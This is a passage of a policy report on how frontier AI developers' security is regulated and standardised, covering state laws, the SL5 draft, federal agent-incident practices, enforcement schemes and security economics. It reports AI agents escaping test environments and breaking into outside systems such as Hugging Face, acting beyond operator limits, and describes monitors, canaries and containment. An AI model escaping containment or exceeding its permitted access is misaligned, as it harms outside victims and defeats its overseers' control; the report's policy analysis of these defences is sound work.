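The clearest punishment in any of the incidents so far is Linwei Ding's prison sentence, which was for violating trade-secret law rather than any security duty. Investigations can still have some effect before they end, because a company that must hand over its records has more reason to keep good ones. But four months of inquiries is too little to tell whether the threat of a penalty makes developers more secure, and the new laws have barely been tried.

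### Objections and replies

#### Cost

Strict rules could slow developers down. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused great cost and delay, and Mitch and colleagues warn that demanding requirements might help foreign competitors that don't face them, such as those in China.

Supporters reply that security failures also cause losses that a developer's accounts leave out, and that a rival who steals a model benefits from the developer's spending without paying for it. This argument is good for measures against theft but weaker for rules about isolating tests, because those rules protect outsiders and do not stop competitors from catching up. Supporters also cannot rely much on the low cost of the present state laws. Those laws cost little largely because the big developers were already publishing plans, and a duty to be secure would cost more.

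#### Advantage to large firms

A company with billions in revenue can afford monitoring and secure data centres more easily than a start-up can. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, raised this concern about OpenAI's request to California.

To protect start-ups, the states apply the security-plan duty only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This weakens the claim that law binds every firm, including the least careful, because a small company with a very capable model and poor security would be exempt. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. The EU avoids this gap by having no revenue threshold for Article 55, but this puts a heavier burden on small developers of powerful models. Regulators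 can reduce that burden by asking less of smaller firms instead of exempting them.

#### Slow rules

The first audits under Illinois's law will come at least 18 months after the governor signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both rebuilt major defences within a few months in 2026, so a statute that listed particular security measures might be out of date before anyone enforced it.

Legislators can write a general duty into law and leave the details to documents that are easier to change, as the EU has done with its Code. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards. SB 53 has a narrower update process, in which California's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, but only to the definitions of who and what the law covers. However, because the state relies on plans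 that developers write themselves, they can adopt a new defence without waiting for permission.

#### Regulators without expertise

California sends developers' reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois uses its emergency management agency. Both agencies may lack people who can judge whether a test environment will contain a capable agent. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes in other industries work less well when the body in charge lacks resources and expertise.

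Supporters say that states can pay for the expertise they need or get it from outside auditors. New York will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and Illinois requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. However, in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The rules against financial ties and payment by result reduce this conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still hesitate to write a harsh report. The number of experts in frontier model safety is also limited, and developers are competing to employ them.

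#### A federal government opposed to new rules

President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. A national security duty looks unlikely while he is in office, regardless of what OpenAI asks for.

States can act without Congress, and their laws can affect how developers operate in other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because leading developers will operate in all three and their laws are largely the same. A company that must keep a plan for California has little reason to run a second, looser operation elsewhere. But this standard covers publishing and following plans, and Congress could remove it. SB 53 says that it does not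 apply where federal law overrides it. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that Congress might copy SB 53 into federal law, which would require developers nationwide to publish a security plan but not to have good security.

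## The case for external standards, alone or backed by law

A bank buying AI services cannot easily tell which frontier developer has better security. It can ask each one how many employees can read its model weights, but any answers it gets will be in different terms. Mitch and colleagues noted that the published security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six different standards and guides. Supporters of external standards want developers to meet one set of written requirements so that buyers can compare their security. Insurers could use the same requirements to set premiums, auditors to plan inspections, and courts to decide whether a company had been careless.

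A common standard also spares each company from deciding for itself how strict its security should be. A head of security who wants to cut read access from three hundred employees to fifty can cite the requirement, and managers know that rivals who want the same customers have to meet it too.

Supporters add that a technical body can revise a standard without waiting for legislators, but the record on speed is mixed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, published practices for agent incidents with two other agencies in October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face. It has moved more slowly on a larger project, a set of security measures tailored to AI systems. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and was still collecting comments on an outline of one part in February 2026. The finished measures will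 be voluntary for developers.

Some supporters would leave enforcement to customers. Others want a legislature to make a standard compulsory, which would combine this remedy with regulation. Both groups need a document that defines good security, and developers already have several to choose from.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard, version 0.1 (March 2026) | SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes developers' staff | Protection of the most capable models against leading states | The developer's own security chief or site manager approves the buildings |
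| Ten key practices (October 2026) | NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Agent incidents during training and testing | Nobody, though the agencies recommend outside auditors |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Two international standards bodies | How a company manages information security | An independent certification firm |
| SOC 2 | The American accountants' institute | A service provider's measures to protect systems and data | An independent accounting firm |

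### The SL5 standard

The strictest of these documents, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for a task force Thiergart co-leads. It describes what a developer would have to build to resist an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the participants as decision-makers and engineers from AI developers, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, with the caveat that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

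The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security measures for organisations that need strong protection. Many entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. The overlay fills some blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would change. Version 0.1 covers 43 entries in ten families.

| Family | Entries | Example of what the SL5 draft adds |
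|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must authorise sensitive operations on weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Computers with direct access to weights run only approved programs |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before they exchange data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | At least two authorised people are present in secure areas at all times |
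| Programme management | 1 | The company monitors staff more closely as their access increases |
| Personnel security | 3 | The company repeats background checks every 13 to 18 months |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts with chip makers specify security features |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Staff inspect hardware for counterfeit or altered parts |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights |
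| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips refuse to run code that lacks a valid digital signature |

This version concentrates on work that takes years, such as putting up a shielded building or redesigning a chip. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, and that work could not be done in six months.

The draft adapts its building rules from those that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms where staff handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielded against stray radio signals and usually without windows. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices or microphones. The draft also requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Chip makers have to design these features before they manufacture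 the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection.

#### One requirement worked through

The limit on outgoing data shows how the overlay works. The entry in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to prevent the removal of information and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. The SL5 draft adds a specific method. The developer keeps every computer with direct access to the weights in an isolated part of its network, and hardware at the boundary caps the rate at which data can leave, which limits theft even if nobody detects it.

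If the weights fill one terabyte and the developer wants a theft to take at least a year, the cap would have to be about 250 kilobits per second, or roughly ten pages of plain text every second. That might be enough for a team of researchers who read the model's answers, but it is far too little for a service with millions of users. The draft suggests ways to fit more answers under the cap, such as deleting the model's working notes from each answer before sending it.

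The cap would also restrict training. Developers may want to train one model across several data centres, which then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make such training infeasible.

The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each company sets its own according to the size of its model and the attackers it fears, so one might choose a limit that makes a theft take a year, while another chooses one that makes it take a month. A customer told only that both companies had followed the draft would not know about this large difference.

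#### What the draft leaves open

The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. If OpenAI had run its tests on such a network, its agents probably couldn't have reached Hugging Face. But the draft is mainly about theft and sabotage by states, and it leaves measures aimed specifically at a developer's own misbehaving models to later versions.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and think the government may have to help. The draft includes a disclosure form modelled on the one for government security clearances, but companies can consult only the sources legally open to private employers.

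The weakest part of the draft is the checking. A government agency normally approves a building for secret material, but the draft leaves this to the developer's chief security officer or a site manager. An appendix lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A bank or a defence ministry would have good reason to want approval from someone outside the developer.

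### The federal practices for agent incidents

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 address the problem the SL5 draft mostly postpones. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of 29 September directed the government to use that term, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They define an "SI control incident" as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set.

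In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face.

The word "uninstructed" excludes cases such as prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in a web page for an agent to read and obey. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed because someone directed the agent to take them, even though the developer did not want them. A company would handle the event as an attack on its system. The distinction is useful because an agent that obeys an intruder needs a different repair from one that breaks its limits unprompted, but investigators may not know for weeks which happened.

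The practices follow the course of an incident:

- **Prepare.** Operators give each agent only the access that its task requires and send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved destinations. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.
- **Detect.** They monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds.
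- **Respond.** They shut down the agent automatically, pause similar agents and keep the weights and logs that investigators will need.
- **Recover.** They rebuild from verified copies and check that the new defences would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If it happened in training, they make sure that the repair does not teach the model to hide such behaviour.
- **Report.** They notify the organisations whose systems the agent compromised, meet any legal duty to report, and volunteer details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

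The agencies' advice to expect mistakes fits the accidental internet connection behind Anthropic's July disclosures. They also want senior leaders to approve the risk before a training run starts or resumes, and outside auditors to assess the defences, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The document is voluntary, so a developer can skip the audit without breaking a rule.

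A co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for developers and neglected the organisations that agents break into. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, he counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the behaviour reached an outside party. He also argues that the practices omit monitoring of the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap matters to victims because their own account records may be the best evidence that an agent cannot alter. The practices do help victims in one respect, because developers are meant to notify them and share timelines. He says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

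Green, a lawyer who belongs to NIST's AI consortium, expects the practices to become the benchmark for reasonable AI design and deployment, and the new definitions to shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. A voluntary document could then gain force without a new law. Hugging Face, for example, could argue in court that a developer had ignored precautions that three federal agencies recommended. But this is a forecast, and a court could decide that a voluntary list is not a measure of reasonable care.

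Contracts seem to need support from external standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to handling incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

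### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

Corporate customers already ask suppliers of all kinds for proof that they meet ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. These standards include the outside checks that the AI-specific documents lack, but their requirements are less demanding.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to run a management system for information security. The company identifies its risks, chooses measures to address them, explains why it left out any measures on a reference list, and reviews the results. A certification firm audits the system and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard that some AI developers cite, applies a similar method to the management of AI.

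A SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's report instead of a certificate. The company describes its system and its security measures, and the accountant judges them against general criteria, such as whether only authorised people have access. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the measures on one date. A "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is more useful to a buyer.

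Under both standards, the company chooses which parts of its business the assessor examines. A developer could have a valid certificate for its customer service while the computers that train its next model fall outside the assessment. Neither standard requires defences against attacks by a leading state or includes guidance on containing an AI agent. A customer such as a bank gets some assurance about its own data but much less about the security of the model weights.

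### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump in which their companies promised an outside audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team checks that these safeguards work. An independent auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

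The outside audit goes further than California's law, which does not require one. But the auditor checks whether the safeguards operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. As in Illinois, a company that set itself low standards could still pass. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they may fill that gap themselves.

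The ten federal practices, published less than three weeks later, could give these auditors a firmer standard to measure against, but the companies would have to choose to use the practices. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### Prescribing measures or results

A standard can specify either what a company must do or what it must achieve. A prescriptive requirement sets out a particular measure, such as allowing no more than fifty employees to read the weights. Under an outcome-based requirement, the company must achieve a result, such as ensuring that no single employee can steal the weights, but can choose how.

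Inspectors can check a prescriptive requirement quickly and consistently across companies. For example, the SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, and anyone can count the devices. But a prescriptive requirement may rule out a better method that engineers find later, or become outdated if the threat changes. An outcome-based requirement stays useful longer and suits companies with different systems, although two competent assessors may disagree about whether a company has met it.

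The highest security level is particularly hard to assess by results, because nobody can stage an attack with a thousand experts and a billion dollars. Assessors have to rely instead on prescribed measures and smaller mock attacks. The containment of agents is easier to test by results, because a developer can put a capable agent in the environment and watch whether it gets out. But a passed test shows only that the agent did not escape on that occasion, and it may miss unknown flaws like the ones through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

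Most proposals therefore mix the approaches. Mitch and colleagues suggest combining prescribed measures, required outcomes and adjustments for risk in a government-enforced scheme. They expect an industry-run scheme to have mainly prescriptive requirements, with some freedom in how companies carry them out.

### Who would enforce a standard

A developer can agree with a standard and still decline to follow it because doing so would delay its next model, so someone has to penalize noncompliance. Mitch and colleagues compared four schemes and rated each on the security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how little it would burden them.

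| Scheme | Developers covered | Who checks | Sanction | RAND's ratings: security; compliance; sparing firms a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers, plus audits | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High; high; low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want to sell to the federal government | Outside assessor | Loss of authorisation | Medium; medium; medium |
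| Certification by an industry body | Those that join | Outside assessor, then a committee | Loss of certification, public disclosure | Medium-low; medium-low; high |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Those that take part | No compulsory check | None | Low; low; high |

These ratings are judgements, and some follow almost directly from each scheme's design. A scheme that covers all high-risk developers and can suspend their operations will score higher for compliance than one that companies may leave.

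A standard backed by law is the scheme with the highest security rating. Congress would create an institute within the Department of Commerce, and the institute would base its requirements on any standards NIST had developed. A developer would register its model, submit a security plan and wait for the institute's approval. It would then face inspections, quarterly risk reports and mock attacks by government testers. The three state laws on frontier AI have no such approval requirement. The scheme would give a regulator the technical standard that those laws lack, but it would need an act of Congress and would cost developers the most.

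The federal-sales scheme could start sooner, because the White House can change purchasing rules without a new law. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and set stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. A developer with little federal business could stay out, and Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict terms might lead more companies to do so.

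An industry body would have still less power over a reluctant developer. It could publish the name of a company that failed, but this would hurt the company only if customers cared. However, engineers from the developers would know which requirements were workable, and companies might take rules they had helped to write more seriously than rules from a ministry.

Private customers may lose influence just as the risk increases. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, once AI systems can automate AI research, a developer will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The model most worth stealing might then have no outside customers. Buyers could demand that the whole company meet the standard, including its research systems, but a developer that earned less from sales would have less reason to agree. Insurers can charge a careless company more to cover ordinary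 losses, but they have little influence over the risk of a catastrophe that they refuse to cover.

The best argument for backing a standard with law, at least for protecting model weights against states, is that a law applies whether or not the developer wants to sell anything. Contracts may be enough for ordinary security, where customers can lose their own data.

### Weak standards, box-ticking and paid assessors

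A body that needs its members' consent may settle for whatever the least willing member already does. Mitch and colleagues expect industry certification to have lenient requirements for this reason. The SL5 draft is far stricter than current practice even though staff from competing developers helped write it, but nobody has to follow it, so their employers gave up nothing by taking part. Those employers might bargain much harder over a text that decided who could win a contract.

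Supporters would answer by proposing graded requirements, like the three tiers in RAND's federal scheme. A small company could start at the lowest tier, and an agency with sensitive work could require the highest. This avoids setting a single standard low enough for every developer to meet, although someone still has to decide which tier a developer needs.

Companies may also work towards the assessment and neglect whatever it leaves out. Before July 2026, an assessor with a conventional checklist could have approved Anthropic's servers and staff access without looking at the tests that outside firms ran for the company. But Anthropic's own security team also overlooked those tests, which suggests that the problem was what the checklist omitted rather than the use of a checklist. Supporters can fairly say that the federal practices now add such tests to every developer's checklist, including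 those of developers that have not yet had an incident. Mock attacks help with the remaining gaps because the attackers can examine things the checklist omits.

The assessor's independence is harder to secure. In most certification, as under Illinois's audit law, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The industry scheme in the RAND study partly addresses this by having a committee review each audit before the certification body grants a certificate, although other developers might sit on that committee. The body could also assign assessors and pay them from a common fund, so that no company could pick a lenient one. Government inspectors would remove the financial tie altogether, but the shortage of experts would remain.

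## Whether AI developers would spend enough without compulsion

If a developer already spends enough on security to avoid its own losses, a law or compulsory standard adds cost for little benefit. The usual economic model for this question, from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), covers how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan.

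### How the Gordon-Loeb model works

If the company spends nothing more on security, an attack has a probability v of succeeding. A successful attack would cost it L dollars. Gordon and Loeb multiply this loss by the probability that anyone attacks at all, but for simplicity we can assume that someone will. Spending z more dollars on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money brings it to zero.

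The company wants to keep the sum of its expected loss and its spending as small as possible:

S(z)L + z

It should keep spending while another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when the saving is exactly a dollar. Finding that point requires a formula for S(z). One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb considered is

S(z) = v/(az + 1)

where a measures how effective the money is. If a is 1 per $1 million, the first million halves the chance of a breach and the second brings it down to a third of the starting level. The saving from one more dollar is then avL/(az + 1)². Setting that equal to one dollar and solving for z gives

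z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If avL is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing extra. Above that point, spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so a loss four times as large justifies only a little more than twice the spending.

### An illustrative case

In a hypothetical example, a developer has v = 0.4 and a = 1 per $1 million. A breach would cost the developer $100 million and other people $900 million.

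| Loss that the developer counts | Spending | Chance of a breach | Developer's expected loss plus spending | Everyone's expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, $100 million | $5.3 million | 6.3% | $11.6 million | $68.6 million |
| The total, $1 billion | $19 million | 2% | $21 million | $39 million |

Moving from the first row to the second costs the developer another $13.7 million and reduces the expected harm by about $43 million. But the developer itself saves only $4.3 million of that, so the move leaves it about $9.4 million worse off. Even a careful, well-informed manager would therefore choose the first row.

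The gap between what a developer would choose to spend and what would be best for everyone depends on who suffers the harm and how large it is. If a breach cost outsiders only $20 million, the best spending for everyone would be $5.9 million, barely more than the developer would choose. If the whole $1 billion were the developer's own loss, it would spend $19 million without any pressure.

### The 37 per cent limit and other weak points

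In their best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of breach formula, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect with no extra security. For the simple formula above, the limit is 25 per cent. The imaginary developer expects to lose $40 million and spends about 13 per cent of that.

The 37 per cent limit does not hold for every formula that meets the model's conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed examples in which the best spending approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one condition on the smoothness of the curve, it approached 100 per cent. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, but he had changed more of the assumptions. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private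 Sector*, cite later proofs that the limit holds in general. Anyone can check Willemson's algebra, so those proofs must rely on a further condition. The limit is therefore a poor guide to an AI developer's budget, particularly as nobody has measured which formula describes such a developer.

The limit also assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the best share of spending, and that a large enough one makes it best to spend nothing. The secure data centres that Nevo proposed could have that effect. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, adapt the model to a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars. They replace the smooth curve with steps because companies can't earn partial ranks.

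A company may not find some secrets worth protecting. In the second of Gordon and Loeb's families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the best level of spending falls back to zero. Their example is a company trying to sell a division, where too many people know about the plan for monitoring to do much good. A training method that an employee can memorise may be similar. The developer could sensibly spend little on guarding it, even if a foreign state would gain a great deal from it.

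Two assumptions fit AI developers especially badly. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, since a company facing ruin would pay more than the formula recommends to avoid the risk. They also assume that a company can reduce its vulnerability but not the threat, although they mention restricting employees' access as an exception. In an agent incident, the developer also controls the threat because it decides whether to run the agent. Stopping a test may therefore be the most effective security measure available, and its main drawback is delayed research.

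### When a rule or subsidy would close the gap

In the illustrative case, a government could make the developer pay for the full $1 billion of harm it causes, and the developer would then choose to spend $19 million on security. A subsidy could achieve the same result, but it would have to cover 90 per cent of every dollar spent. The law could instead require the developer to spend $19 million. The expected penalty for ignoring that law would have to exceed $9.4 million, so a single $1 million fine, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, would not be enough.

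All this assumes that the government can see how much security it is getting. Gordon and colleagues examined the more realistic case in which an inspector can verify one kind of spending but not another. In their example, an inspector can check how promptly a company installs software patches, but the quality of its software is harder to judge.

Suppose a developer splits its money between patching and the software that isolates its test agents, and the chance of a breach is 0.4/((1 + x)(1 + y)), where x and y are the millions spent on each. These numbers are again only illustrative.

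| Situation | Patching | Isolation | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer divides $6 million in the best way | $3 million | $3 million | 2.5% |
| A law requires $5 million of patching and the budget stays the same | $5 million | $1 million | 3.3% |
| The same law applies and the developer raises its budget | $5 million | $3 million | 1.7% |

A law requiring $3 million of patching makes security worse if it shifts money within a fixed budget that the developer already spends well. The same law would improve security if the developer had been spending badly, with $1 million on patching and $5 million on isolation, but legislators would have to know where the mistake was. Gordon and colleagues conclude that a rule is sure to help if it increases one kind of spending without reducing any other.

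A rule about results would avoid this problem, but there appears to be little agreement on how to measure a company's level of security. The measure could be the number of breaches, the time taken to repair them or the total cost to society.

Frontier developers probably don't have fixed security budgets, given the money they have raised and the staff they moved to security in 2026. Skilled people may be a tighter limit than money. Anthropic delayed its advanced prototypes because it needed the same people to harden its existing systems, a situation that resembles the second row of the table. A law that required a lot of documentation from a small security team could also take people away from other work.

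Gordon and colleagues also asked executives what would persuade their firms to spend more. The executives favoured cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives, and thought that priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and technical help would do little. Their answers are not strong evidence, because people asked about incentives can be expected to prefer cash. The answers do give some support to Nevo's plan for public funding. They also give some reason to doubt that federal purchasing would change much, although a frontier developer may want government business more than the surveyed firms did.

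### Whether customers and investors punish breaches

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that companies ignore the harm they do to others. Executives interviewed by Gordon and colleagues gave such harm little or no weight when deciding on security spending. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind security rules in other US industries, including some run by industry itself, had acted because they believed market forces were not enough. But customers and investors could still make a company act as if it cared about this harm, by leaving after a breach.

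In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for this reaction at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from its customers, and the company seems to have learned of the theft only when a journalist reported it on 2 September. The researchers obtained one large bank's records of the debit card payments it processed at 302 stores during the 20 weeks around that date.

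Every store belonged to Home Depot, the company that had lost the data, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Hydari and colleagues instead compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only at the stores near a Lowe's. If customers punished Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at those stores.

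They found no such fall. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ranged from a drop of roughly 16 per cent to a rise of about 19 per cent. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The comparison would miss any loss that affected both groups equally, such as customers who put off a new kitchen. It covers one breach at one retailer and only the first eleven weeks.

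Some evidence points the other way. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Janakiraman and others of a breach at a retailer that affected customers in only one of its sales channels. Those customers spent less in that channel, but many moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect on spending faded with time.

There was no clear sign that Home Depot's customers left after their own card numbers were stolen. AI developers' corporate customers may be more demanding than retail shoppers, but those who lose nothing in an agent incident have even less reason to leave than Home Depot's customers did.

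Investors also seem to forgive breaches. Gordon and colleagues reviewed research, none of it newer than 2011, on how share prices respond to breaches. Some breaches caused a significant fall, most did not, and the effect had shrunk over time. Investors may have grown used to breaches, or companies may have become better at limiting the damage. In the same report's case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, a major breach often reduced earnings that year but usually made little difference to long-term share performance. Senior executives often lost their jobs, though, which may worry a manager more than a fall in the share price.

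This evidence is old, and none of it concerns AI. Investors in a frontier developer might react more strongly to the theft of its main product than shareholders did to the loss of customers' card numbers.

### Whether developers keep costly commitments

A company might also spend more on security than its narrow interest requires because it has promised to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test of this because the company publishes revisions to the policy.

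On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

AI Lab Watch, a publication critical of AI companies' safety practices, considers the exclusion more serious. It covers staff who can request access to systems that process model weights, who are the people best placed to copy the weights. AI Lab Watch adds that many outsiders can hack an employee, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to outsiders. It presumes that Anthropic made the change "at the last minute" because the company had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version.

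Anthropic was free to rewrite its own ASL-3 standard a week before applying it. That timing makes it plausible that the company trimmed the standard to what it could manage, but does not prove it. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it, partly to gain practice with the measures. If so, the company may have trimmed the standard and still taken on an expensive one earlier than it had to.

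Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old pledge also had an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the overall risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation.

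The 2026 policy relies more on published goals, which Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. That embarrassment would harm Anthropic, but much less than falling behind a competitor would.

The other leading developers have also allowed for their safeguards to depend on what rivals do. AI Lab Watch quotes an OpenAI policy that lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

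These clauses are better evidence about competition than any outsider's model, because in them the companies say that their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The companies have a legitimate reason for this, since a pause by one careful company might achieve little if a careless one took its place. But it means that each company's promise weakens as competition grows. AI Lab Watch also points out that a developer cannot easily prove how secure it is, so rivals may suspect it of cutting corners even when it isn't. Outside inspection could help, whether required by law or by contract.

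Developers have kept some promises. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although a report costs a developer much less than a pause would.

### What developers stand to lose

The best reason to expect adequate spending is that model weights are valuable to the company that trained them, so it would lose a lot if they were stolen (a large L in the Gordon-Loeb model). AI Lab Watch expects this loss to grow once models can greatly speed up AI research, because a thief could then use a stolen copy to overtake its owner. Fear of a large loss does seem to affect security budgets in other industries. The survey *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* lists it among the drivers of security spending.

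The size of the developer's loss would depend on who stole the weights. A commercial rival would take customers. A foreign intelligence service that used the weights to write attack programs might never compete with the developer, and the victims of those programs would bear most of the harm. Any figure for either case is a guess, because none of the known incidents is a confirmed theft of weights.

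One company's security spending may also do less good than it appears to, because it may only move the theft to another company. A state that wants a frontier model, and does not mind whose, will try the least protected developer. Each developer therefore has a strong private reason to be harder to rob than its rivals, but not to reach the level of security that would stop the state everywhere.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accepted large costs when they paused training, even though outsiders had suffered much of the direct harm. A company that counted only its immediate losses would probably have done less. Anthropic also began its security push before it knew of its own incidents.

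Still, both companies could expect investigations, lawsuits and new laws, so some of their apparently voluntary restraint may have been an attempt to avoid compulsion. The timing also fits a pattern that Gordon and colleagues found in their case studies, in which firms sharply raised security spending after a serious breach. Waiting for a breach is tolerable when a company can recover from its first one, but it works badly for model weights, which the developer cannot get back once stolen, and for agent incidents, where the harm falls on others.

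## Whether security spending lowers incident rates

The Gordon-Loeb model assumes that extra spending makes a breach less likely. Researchers have found this hard to confirm in real companies, partly because they can count only the incidents that companies notice and report. Better security can also change how many incidents a company notices.

### How incident counts mislead

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and notices 40 of them. It then spends more on security, including monitoring. The next year it has only 60 incidents but notices 80 per cent of them, or 48.

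| | Before the spending | After the spending |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share that the company detects | 40% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 48 |

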